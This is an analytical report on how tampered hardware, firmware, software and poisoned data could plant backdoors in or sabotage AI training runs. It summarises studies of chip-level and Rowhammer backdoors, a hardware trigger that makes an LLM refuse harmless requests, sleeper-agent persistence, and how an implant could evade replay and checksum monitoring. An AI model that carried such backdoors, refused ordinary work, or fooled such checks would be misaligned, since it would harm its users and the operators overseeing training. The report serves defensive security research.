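Most experiments with malicious circuits concern models that have already been trained. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. They slightly changed the model and designed a circuit that overrode its answer when a chosen pattern appeared in a picture. The altered model alone put at most 0.6% of the patterned pictures in the attacker's chosen category, but adding the circuit raised the rate to as much as 100%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

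The models were small by current standards. The largest, VGG-16, has about 138 million weights. The circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's size and power use, according to design software. *HAMLOCK* argues that hardware tests would miss such a circuit but does not run any. It also excludes GPUs, because its scenario concerns custom chips for small devices.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. One of its backdoors made a model refuse harmless requests. An altered version of Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights, refused 9% of requests containing the trigger on trusted hardware and 99.7% on hardware with the malicious circuit. On a 70-billion-weight model, the success rate ranged from 78% to 96% depending on the task.

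The hardware evidence is weaker than those rates suggest. The team added its circuit to an open-source chip design that runs a model of about 260,000 weights. The circuit added only four logic blocks to about 233,000 and raised estimated power use by 0.07%. The results for the larger models presumably come from software that imitated the circuit.

One variant responded to a word the model wrote itself, so nobody had to type the trigger. That would help an attacker who can't send requests to an isolated model. But both studies assume the attacker can edit the model's weights as well as the chip. In their main scenario, a customer hands a trained model to a supplier, who fits it to a custom chip. A developer with its own GPU cluster has no reason to give its weights to the GPU manufacturer, so the attacker would need an insider or another implant to make the edits.

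An attacker who never sees the model can still damage its results. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes tampering with a compiler that turns a trained model into a circuit for a reprogrammable chip. The attack was tested on two small image classifiers running on a PYNQ-Z1, an inexpensive development board. The most damaging version cut accuracy from 93% to 10% on one model and from 84% to 10% on the other, no better than guessing among ten categories. The mildest lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The classifiers ran at nearly their normal speed in every case.

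The compiler's built-in check missed the tampering because it tests a single input and then resets the circuit, and the malicious logic did not act until the fifth input. An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would have exposed the harsh versions immediately, but the mildest might have passed as the normal loss of accuracy from converting the model.

Quiet degradation could also begin in a chip factory. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, Heidary and Joardar (2026) simulated small wiring changes that left a chip's arithmetic correct at first but made some transistors wear out sooner. After four simulated years, average accuracy had fallen by 51% for one family of image models and 14% for transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. The attack required no knowledge of the models. But an attacker could not aim this wear at a particular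 run, and a run like Beam's lasts only three weeks. Operators would more likely notice more chips becoming unreliable and replace them.

### Ordinary chips that disagree

A backdoor can depend on hardware that nobody has tampered with. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects the total, and different GPUs add in different orders. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), the exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

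The team adjusted image models until such differences changed the label of one chosen picture. They tested three models on five NVIDIA GPU set-ups, including an A100 partitioned in software for sharing. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair of set-ups, except that the full and partitioned A100s gave identical results for one model. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The success rate fell as the attacker chose more pictures, and the method was no longer effective beyond about four.

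The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model. The security company CertiK altered one of Alibaba's Qwen models so that the same greeting produced a polite reply on an A100 and opened the Calculator app on a MacBook.

In both demonstrations the attacker shaped the model and did not alter the hardware, so they are evidence about untrusted models more than about implants. They also mean that a developer who tests a model on one type of chip can't assume it will behave identically on another. The same rounding differences make it harder to check a training run by replaying its steps.

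### Faults during training

A few researchers have studied attacks on the training phase. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed was the first fault attack on training. They disturbed some of a network's calculations whenever it processed pictures from one chosen category. The finished network worked normally, but the attacker could construct noisy pictures that it assigned to that category. The attack's success rate ranged from 60% to 100%, with as few as 25 disturbed neurons. The networks were tiny and recognised handwritten digits.

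*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to three larger image networks during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further for a new task. The attack's best success rates on the three networks were 98%, 98% and 89%, and it reduced normal accuracy by no more than 0.8% on average. Further training on examples of the attack cut its success rate to about 5%, but a defender would have to know of the attack to make those examples.

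These two studies assume an attacker who can cause the right faults at the right moment. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues also assume access to the model's weights and code. Their results show what such faults would do to a model, but not whether anyone could cause them in a working training server. The attacker also has to know which category each training picture belongs to. Ordinary training text for a language model has no such labels, so an implant would need to recognise the relevant passages itself.

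*DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, came closer to a real attack. It used Rowhammer, the memory-disturbing technique that other researchers later applied to GPUs, to flip bits in ordinary computer memory while a model was being fine-tuned. Between 11 and 49 flips were enough to plant a backdoor that worked 97.8% of the time on average, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 0.1%. The backdoor also survived longer fine-tuning and changes to the training settings.

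This result matters for isolated sites because the team worked out which bits to flip beforehand, on copies of the model they had trained themselves, so they did not need to see the victim's current weights. The attack still relied on a program running on the same machine, which tracked roughly how far training had progressed. It also required a publicly available starting model, knowledge of the task and a small sample of the victim's data. The victim models were image classifiers trained on CPUs. An attacker would have a starting model if the developer were fine-tuning a published language model such as Beam, but not if the developer were training a new one from random weights.

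In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (July 2026) presented a more adaptable attack that uses a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running models. The add-on needs no prior knowledge of the victim's model or settings because it reads what it needs during training. An outside accomplice plants a specially marked image in the training data, and the add-on strengthens its effect. With one poisoned image, the attack had a success rate above 97% on three standard image datasets, whereas poisoning on that scale normally has almost no effect.

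An air gap would not stop this attack. The add-on can enter with imported software and the picture with imported data, and the two need no contact afterwards because they rely on a secret set in advance. In a separate test, the add-on hid the training settings in the finished model's weights, where a partner could read them if the developer released the model.

(A)iSpy is software, and a careful developer might catch it by reviewing the code that enters the site. But a hardware implant, such as a tampered DPU, might be able to install similar software after that review. This seems more realistic than a circuit that plants a backdoor by itself, because the software can adapt to the run. Nobody has publicly tested a hardware implant that installs such software.

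As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that trained a large language model on malicious hardware. The closest work uses malicious software, temporary memory faults in small systems, or accidental faults.

### Hostile workers and averaged gradients

In research on distributed training, each GPU or server is a "worker" that calculates a gradient from its own share of the data. A hostile worker may send any numbers in place of that gradient. Computer scientists call such a worker Byzantine, after a thought experiment about treacherous generals.

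Most large training programs simply average the workers' gradients. Suppose there are 10,000 equal workers, and one adds an error *e* to its gradient. The average then shifts by *e* ÷ 10,000. To shift it by 1% of its normal size, the worker must send an error of

*0.01 × 10,000 = 100 times the size of the average gradient.*

A program that records the size of each worker's contribution could detect this. The change would be less obvious than the figure of 100 suggests, because each worker sees only a little data and its gradient varies a lot at random. Most of that variation cancels out in the average. Suppose a typical worker's gradient is 30 times the size of the average. If the error points in an unrelated direction, the hostile contribution is √(30² + 100²), or about 104 times the size of the average, which is about three and a half times the usual size of a worker's contribution.

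An attacker with more tampered workers could hide more easily, provided that they all push in the same direction:

| Tampered workers out of 10,000 | Error each must add, relative to the average gradient | Size of each contribution, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 1.05 times |
| 100 | Equal | 1.001 times |
| 10,000 | One hundredth | Practically unchanged |

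Averaging therefore protects well against a few altered machines but poorly against altered firmware across the whole cluster. Comparing the workers with one another wouldn't help against such firmware, since they would all be wrong in the same way.

A steady shift of 1% per step can matter because it accumulates, while random movements mostly cancel over time. With the same invented numbers, random variation moves the average by about 30% at each step (30 ÷ √10,000 = 0.3). After *T* steps, the steady shift adds up to 0.01 × *T* and the random part to about 0.3 × √*T*. The two are equal after 900 steps, and large runs take many thousands. Training counteracts changes that make the model's predictions worse, but it is much less likely to undo a change that affects only inputs missing from the training data, which is the kind of change a backdoor needs.

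In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if a training run simply averages its workers' gradients, a single hostile worker that is free to send any gradient can force the average to any value by sending one that outweighs all the others. They proposed a different rule, which chooses a gradient close to most of the rest and ignores outliers.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that hostile workers could defeat several rules that screen out corrupted gradients by keeping their changes within the normal variation among workers. Corrupting a fifth of the workers halved the accuracy of a small image model. The attack also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. Rules that compare individual gradients are hard to use with very large models, because the cluster has to store and exchange many separate gradients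 instead of one running total.

In these studies, a hostile worker is a complete computer that can calculate a harmful gradient. A tampered network card handles only the parts of gradients that pass through it, often without access to the text that produced them or the rest of the model. It could easily corrupt them, but to push the model towards a chosen behaviour it would need the right gradient direction in advance, and that direction changes as the weights change.

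### Weights and checkpoints on one device

Averaging gradients across GPUs dilutes an error only if the error enters before the averaging. In many large clusters, each GPU keeps the master copy of one share of the weights. It receives the averaged gradient for that share, applies the optimizer, and sends the new weights to the GPUs that need them. If something alters a weight at that point, the other GPUs copy the altered value in full.

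The simple training rule, *new weight = old weight − η × gradient*, shows how large the difference is. Take a learning rate η of 0.0001 and an attacker who wants to change a weight of 0.01 by 1%, or 0.0001, in one step. An implant with access to the stored weight changes it by 0.0001. A single worker among 10,000 would have to add an error *e* to its gradient such that

*0.0001 × e ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001, so e = 10,000.*

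An error of 10,000 in a quantity that is usually far below 1 would be easy to notice. But the same attacker with access to the stored weight would make a change no larger than training might make by itself.

Small changes to stored weights can be enough for a backdoor. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, planted one in a small image classifier by flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits in real memory. The backdoor worked 92% of the time, and the model kept over 89% accuracy on normal pictures. However, the attackers could calculate which bits to flip because they knew the weights and the weights were fixed, whereas weights keep changing during training.

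An implant in a device that averages gradients would also have a strong influence on training. In a common method, each worker adds up one slice of the gradient across all workers and then distributes the total. Some network switches can also do the addition. An error introduced after the addition affects that slice at full strength.

An attacker could also tamper with saved checkpoints. A checkpoint's weights stay fixed until the next restart, when every GPU loads them. Large runs restart often, so an altered checkpoint would soon be loaded. A storage device that alters a checkpoint could therefore affect the whole model without altering any gradients. A hash taken before the file leaves the GPU server would reveal the change, unless the implant is in the server that calculates the hash.

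### What 250 poisoned documents show

The best evidence that small changes can redirect the training of a language model comes from poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 experiment in which Souly and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, used 250 malicious documents to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models grew, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

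So few documents can have an effect because hardly anything in the rest of the data counteracts them. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it doesn't teach the model to unlearn the response. For the same reason, averaging doesn't dilute a backdoor away. Its effect depends on how often the trigger appears in training and what the model learns each time.

A few hardware errors would not necessarily do the same. When training data includes a poisoned document, the victim's own training program calculates how to change the current weights to make the attacker's response more likely, and it does so correctly whatever the model's design. An implant that alters gradients without such a document would have to supply those changes itself. It would need either to run the attacker's text through the entire model, which is spread across many GPUs, or to carry changes prepared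 for weights that did not exist when the attacker built it.

A tampered storage server or DPU could instead add poisoned documents to the data after the developer has filtered it, and the model would then train on them. Their effect would be as well established as in the 2025 experiment, at least for simple backdoors. It is unproven whether a device could insert them unnoticed. A developer who records a hash of each batch after filtering, and checks it on the machine that uses the batch, would have a fair chance of catching the change.

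### Backdoors that testing cannot find

An attacker who plants a backdoor also wants it to escape notice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their proofs cover classifiers and rely on widely accepted cryptographic assumptions.

One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The person who trains the classifier adds a hidden check, like the one used to verify a digital signature. Someone with the secret key can then make a tiny change to an input and get whatever answer they want. An efficient tester who lacks the key and can only try inputs cannot find even one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the clean one. An expert who reads the model's internals might recognise the added check.

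Another construction hides the backdoor from an expert who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to a type of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with those random numbers.

That detail is relevant to hardware because a tampered device might supply or alter random numbers. But modern training programs usually generate them in software from a recorded starting value, so a developer could regenerate them on another machine and compare. The proof also doesn't extend to large language models, whose weights normally all change during training. In both constructions, the attacker is the person doing the training and has complete control over it.

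The theory limits what a defender can learn by examining a finished model, but it doesn't make the backdoor easier to insert with an implant. A developer who worries about such backdoors has to protect the training process, because a clean test result proves little.

### Objections to feasibility

Chip designs are fixed years before a cluster trains a particular model, so the designer of a malicious circuit would have to predict how the developer will arrange the model, which number format the developer will use and which chip will hold which weights. *HAMLOCK* avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker also controls the software that assigns a model's neurons to parts of the chip, but a GPU buyer writes much of that software itself.

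Firmware is more flexible than a fixed circuit because an attacker can prepare it shortly before delivery, and software like (A)iSpy can learn the details of a training run while it is under way. But an adaptive implant is also larger and more complex than a fixed circuit, and has more ways to fail or attract attention.

Training software also changes during a project, so an implant that once held an important share of the weights may later hold a different one. These changes are less likely to disrupt attacks on basic operations, because every version of the software still multiplies and adds. Ahmed and colleagues' malicious logic and Heidary and Joardar's wiring changes both worked without knowledge of the model. But these attacks cause damage or degradation, and more general attacks have less control over what the model learns.

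Suppose an attacker has to guess five things correctly, such as the model's layout, the number format, the location of the weights, the stage of training and the operators' monitoring. If each guess has a 60% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, all five will be right about 8% of the time. An attacker with inside knowledge would have much better odds.

Later training might erase what an implant has done, but it can't be relied on to remove a well-established backdoor. After learning from a huge body of text, a language model goes through several shorter stages that teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Networks tend to forget behaviour that training no longer reinforces, but Cai and colleagues' backdoor survived extended fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors they had deliberately trained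 into language models persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. It is unknown whether hardware errors could establish a backdoor that firmly.

Logged loss curves also make tampering harder to hide, but they are much less likely to reveal small or targeted changes than random damage. A backdoor can leave the loss on ordinary text unchanged, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that even accidental GPU faults could change what a model learned while its loss looked normal.

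The strength of the objections varies across the three outcomes. They barely weaken the claim that tampered hardware could cause crude damage. They make quiet degradation uncertain, since it might be too weak to matter. They are strong against the claim that hardware errors alone could plant a chosen hidden behaviour, and the replies mostly depend on the implant installing software or altering data.

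### The cheaper way in

An attacker who wants a hidden behaviour can avoid nearly all these difficulties by planting text on the public web. Operators bring training data across the air gap anyway, and the attacker needs no access to a supplier, no firmware signing key and no knowledge of the cluster. To get an expected 250 documents into the training data, the attacker would have to plant 25,000 if 1% survived filtering and selection, or 2,500 if 10% did.

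Filtering of training data is not yet good enough to push attackers towards tampering with hardware. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had been given an exact description of the attack. In other research they cite, models learned both a trigger and the harmful response by generalising from data that contained neither. They also report a study of 24 leading models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

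Attackers who poison training data through web pages also risk less if the tampering is found than attackers who use implants. A developer can seldom prove who wrote a suspicious page or why, and the author can publish more. After finding an implant, the developer has a physical object or a piece of firmware to study, along with a list of everyone who handled the machine.

Poisoned web text has drawbacks besides its uncertain effect. Other developers, including those in the attacker's own country, may collect the same pages, and text on the public web rarely reaches the private datasets used late in training. An implant affects only the machines that contain it and can act after the data has passed every filter. It therefore makes most sense for an attacker whose target trains mainly on private or carefully checked data, or one who would settle for slowing the work or spoiling the model.

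## What accidental hardware faults show about training

Nobody has published a test of malicious chips in a large training run, but faulty chips regularly end up in such runs and accidentally produce wrong results. Operators have begun to measure how these errors affect the model, and their measurements are the closest thing to a natural experiment on tampered hardware.

### Wrong answers without an error

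A hardware fault can crash a program or trigger an alarm that stops it, as when error-correcting code finds an error that it can't repair. In silent data corruption, the hardware returns a wrong result and the program carries on. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike silent corruption, crashes and alarms immediately alert engineers to a problem.

Engineers first studied the problem in ordinary processors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) described errors at Facebook that the processors' own error reporting missed and that could take months to trace. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores at Google that had passed the factory's tests but occasionally miscalculated. A small change to a program could make such a core much more or less reliable. According to ZenML's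 *LLMOps database*, Meta now puts the rate of such faults at about one per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays.

GPUs have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Their error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Some of the faulty GPUs miscalculated in one number format but not in others.

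### How often it happens

Meta published the best-known record of interruptions to a large training run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times, 47 of them for planned maintenance. Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and six (1.4%) to silent data corruption.

Meta has since reported on a larger run, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions. Hardware again caused 78%, but silent corruption and related numerical errors now accounted for 37, or 5.5%. All 37 came from seven servers, so part of the increase may reflect a few bad machines that failed repeatedly. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out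 of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and engineers worked out which server held them. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure of some kind every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its first Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM*. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a more exact figure for a later model. The system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or about one step in 6,700 overall.

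These figures include only the corruption that somebody noticed. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for unnoticed corruption by checking calculations during ByteDance's training runs. In 35 million GPU-hours they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure.

| Training | Scale | Silent corruption found |
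|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 6 interruptions |
| Later Meta run | 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, from 7 servers |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 Google chips | About 1 step in 6,700 |
| ByteDance | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents, 15 of them without a visible failure |

ByteDance's rate equals one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate for a different kind of chip. If the same share of incidents stayed hidden at Meta, the Llama 3 run had about 36 incidents rather than six. This is only a rough estimate because the hardware and the checks differed.

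### Training on machines known to be faulty

The most detailed evidence on what these errors do to a model comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The team obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had barred from use after tests revealed silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and settings. They used a compiler that fixed the order of the calculations to rule out rounding differences. All the healthy machines therefore produced identical results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

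An early error affects everything calculated after it, so the team measured the errors at three levels. They began with single blocks of the model, copying the healthy machine's values over the faulty machine's after each block so that the next block started with correct values. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The worst got about 3% of the values wrong in one type of block, while the best got fewer than one in a trillion wrong. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large. The errors often came in bursts separated by long periods of correct work.

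Next, the team let each machine finish a whole training step before restoring the correct weights. They compared the faulty gradient with the correct one:

*relative error = size of (faulty gradient − correct gradient) ÷ size of correct gradient*

The largest relative error in any step was 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error stayed below 2%. So a few wildly wrong values made little difference to the gradient as a whole.

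Finally, the team stopped correcting the errors. The weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones, but the training loss stayed almost identical. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights drifted too. Machines with frequent errors drifted at about the same rate as machines with rare ones. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that normal training then makes the two models diverge.

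Training that takes a different path can still produce an equally good model. The team also fine-tuned a published model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and the models from nearly all the faulty machines scored within about one percentage point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy machine's on up to about 6% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine had at least as large an effect, changing 6.7% of the answers.

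The exception was one machine on which the loss jumped near the end of the CosmosQA training, and the finished model scored zero. The same machine produced normal models on other question sets. The loss also jumped on other machines in the middle of training, but those models had time to recover.

The fault that best resembles a hidden implant was on a machine called Node 10. It corrupted calculations and gradients throughout, but the machine's loss never visibly differed from the healthy machine's, so an operator who watched only the loss would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

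The study probably overstates the effect of one bad machine in a large cluster, because each model trained entirely on faulty hardware. It may understate the danger in other ways, because the runs were short, the models were fairly small, and copying values between machines reduced the load, which made errors rarer.

Three of the same researchers then trained models on 12 faulty machines to study what makes training fragile (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025, *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*). With cautious settings, the worst final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy machine's. With a learning rate ten times higher, five machines did clearly worse, and training broke down completely on one. The higher rate also gave the healthy machine its best result, so a developer might well choose it.

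Faults did the most harm early in training. When the team kept the high learning rate but started from a checkpoint produced by a healthy machine after 2,000 steps, the worst gap shrank to 0.05%. Model size also mattered. One machine made no errors on the standard model, but on a much wider one it eventually produced "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Skipping the affected steps did not save the run, because the gradients had already begun to explode.

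### Faults that researchers add on purpose

Where a faulty machine makes errors depends on which circuit is damaged. Researchers can inject faults in software to choose where errors occur and compare the results for different locations.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults into three language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults produced NaN values or a brief jump in the loss, and others changed the weights permanently. Repeating the latest training step whenever a weight update looked suspicious largely prevented the damage.

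Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that a fault's location matters a great deal in the forward pass. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to had lasting effects on training. In the backward pass, location mattered much less than the size of the gradients. Protecting the vulnerable points kept two small models close to normal and slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

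Zheng and colleagues tested how much corruption can go unnoticed in the training loss. They changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. At first, the loss differed from a clean run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

Checking for NaN and infinite values is a common safeguard, but it misses most corrupted values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that only about 1% of 600 million corrupted values from simulated GPU faults were NaN or infinite. The check may still catch more than 1% of faults, because one fault can corrupt many values and a single NaN among them is enough to raise an alarm.

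### From random faults to deliberate ones

These results suggest that crude tampering would often achieve little. A saboteur who added small random errors would probably produce a slightly different model, not a worse one. Larger errors can make the loss jump, and the operators would then return to an earlier checkpoint. The damage is greatest when training is already unstable, but a saboteur whose implant is behind an air gap can't cause or observe that instability.

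But deliberate errors may behave differently from random ones. As in the earlier example of averaged gradients, small errors in the same direction accumulate, while random errors mostly cancel out. The 5.1% error that Ma and colleagues measured therefore does not mean that a deliberate 5% error would be harmless. Xia and colleagues' results also suggest that an attacker who could choose where errors occurred might do more harm than random faults do. None of these studies shows that an attacker could choose those places well without observing the training run.

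Routine faults also help hide sabotage. When training goes wrong, engineers at ByteDance usually suspect the software first and may spend days or weeks looking for a bug. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that started from the same checkpoint. At least six had jumps in the loss, at different steps, while others ran normally. The engineers correctly concluded that the hardware was faulty, because a software bug would normally appear at the same point in every run. However, an implant that acted intermittently could have produced the same pattern.

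Operators who find a faulty GPU have little reason to ask whether someone caused the fault deliberately. At ByteDance's rate, the operator of a cluster of 10,000 GPUs running all year would find about 33 faulty ones. If one of these contained an implant and the operator sent three at random to a laboratory, the chance that the implanted GPU would be among them is about 9%.

An attacker's attempt to slow the work could similarly be mistaken for normal variation. The speed of the Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the GPUs. The usual health checks test whether a machine works correctly and often miss one that is only slow. *GUARD* is a system for finding these slow machines.

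Accidental faults give an implant only limited cover, because they follow patterns that an implant might break. Every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU. Zheng and colleagues found that a faulty GPU's error rate usually rises over time. Defects also tend to occur independently across machines, so if many GPUs from one delivery began making the same error in the same week, the operator should suspect a common cause. That cause might be a bad production batch or a software bug rather than an attack, but an operator who replaces each part without comparing the failures would miss the pattern.

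### How operators find bad machines

Before a machine enters service, operators run stress tests, which are demanding calculations with known answers. These tests miss many faults. At ByteDance they caught only 25% of the confirmed cases, and another 40% appeared around a year after installation, when the circuits had begun to wear out. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives an example in which testing before use found 12% of the defective machines and later tests found 29%. More than half were found in other ways.

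A test can also miss a fault that is already present. Some GPUs fail only on particular operations and ranges of numbers, which a standard test may not include. Others fail very rarely. If a fault appears once in 10,000 repetitions of a calculation, a test that repeats it 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Some of ByteDance's GPUs failed only once in 100 million repetitions.

Testing therefore has to continue after installation. Meta (2025) uses one system to test its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during repairs and firmware updates. A second runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. A third looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that ordinary programs report, without running any tests. Meta says this third system finds 41% more faults than the test-based methods.

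Replay tests machines on the real training work. The operator goes back to a checkpoint, repeats the same steps on the same data, and compares the results from different machines. Healthy machines must give identical results, so the operator has to fix the order of every calculation and message. Zheng and colleagues found that this slowed training by less than 0.01%. Their system first finds the group of machines whose results differ, so that training can resume without it, and then looks for the faulty GPU within the group.

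The system identified 40 faulty GPUs at ByteDance. In a comparison on real cases, standard hardware tools caught 30%, monitoring the loss and gradients caught 25%, and replay caught 100%. The figure for replay may be an overestimate, since the cases seem to be largely the ones it had found. Replay caught 91% of the faults that the team injected deliberately.

Replay usually starts only after something has looked wrong. Lei and colleagues instead check calculations as training proceeds. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, A and B, and there is a cheap way to check the result:

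*(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)*

Here 1 stands for a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. If the row totals of the result don't match the totals on the right-hand side, the system repeats part of the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares values that the training program calculates twice anyway. These checks slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%. In a separate trial on eight machines that had passed earlier tests, the system identified all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, found two.

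### Devices that behave well when tested

A GPU at ByteDance with a known memory fault passed every offline test after a restart, but a month later it was corrupting training again. An implant could deliberately behave the same way if it could distinguish tests from real work.

| Method | Would it catch a device that behaves well when tested? |
|---|---|
| Stress tests before use | No |
| Regular tests during service | Only if the device can't tell them from real work |
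| Watching the loss and gradients | Only if the errors are large |
| Replay after an alarm | Often, but something must raise the alarm first |
| Checks during training | Probably, if the device can't influence the check |

Comparing replays may also miss an implant that acts only once, because every machine may behave correctly the second time. An operator who had recorded checksums during the original run could still see that the first result was different, and might trace it to a machine. Google's system compares such checksums from each device.

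Checks during training are harder to avoid because they examine the training computation itself. But engineers designed them to catch accidental faults, and much of the checking runs on the suspect GPU. A damaged circuit is unlikely to make an error that leaves every checksum correct. An attacker who knew how the check worked might be able to produce such an error, and firmware that controlled the whole GPU might be able to falsify the check itself.

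Comparing results between machines also works only if some of the machines are sound. Zheng and colleagues say their system can't resolve a case where every copy of the calculation has the same error. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently, but altered firmware installed across a whole cluster could cause the same error on every machine. Their fallback is to compare the results with those from machines known to be good. An isolated site would need to get those machines from a separate source, and if they used a different chip model, ordinary rounding differences would prevent an exact comparison.

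## Power, cooling and building controls as routes to sabotage

A saboteur who can't make a GPU miscalculate unnoticed can still stop it by cutting off its power or cooling. Power and cooling equipment has its own controllers and firmware, and the people who maintain it are seldom the ones who run the servers. It may also have its own external connections, which remain in place if the air gap covers only the computers.

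### What a training site depends on

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers in a substation, which often belongs to the power company, lower the voltage, and smaller transformers near the building lower it again. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of batteries and electronics. If the grid fails, the UPS takes over at once and carries the load until generators start. Some sites keep the batteries in the server rooms, and others keep them in separate rooms.

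Heat leaves through a similar chain. The liquid that cools the chips passes its heat to a second water loop, which leads to chillers or outdoor cooling towers. The pumps and chillers also need electricity, and liquid-cooled racks leave operators little time to respond if the cooling equipment stops. Suppose a rack gives off 120 kilowatts of heat and the loop holds 200 litres of water per rack. Warming that water by one degree Celsius takes about 840 kilojoules, which the rack gives off in about seven seconds. If the chillers stopped while the pumps kept running, the water would warm by ten degrees in about 70 seconds. Tanks of cold water give operators more time, and GPUs slow down and eventually switch off to prevent damage.

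A building management system monitors and controls much of this equipment. It collects readings from sensors and sends settings to small industrial computers, called programmable logic controllers, that run the pumps, valves and fans.

Sites install duplicates of important equipment, but duplicates sometimes fail together. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) described an outage at its computing centre that began with a blown part in one UPS, which then failed to switch to the generators. The laboratory had three sets of chillers and pumps, each on a different UPS, but they all stopped and staff had to start shutting down computers. At the time of the presentation, engineers did not know why the other sets had failed. A saboteur would have to know about such a hidden dependence to rely on it, and the laboratory itself had not known about this one.

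### Lines that bypass the air gap

The companies that make chillers and backup power units often also maintain them, and remote access lets one technician look after many sites. Claroty (2025), which sells security for such equipment, studied more than 467,000 building management devices at 529 organisations, including data centres, hotels, hospitals and factories. Facilities staff used to run these systems with no internet connection, but owners are now putting them online. Claroty says the main dangers include outside firms' unsupervised use of remote-access tools, default passwords and old protocols without encryption.

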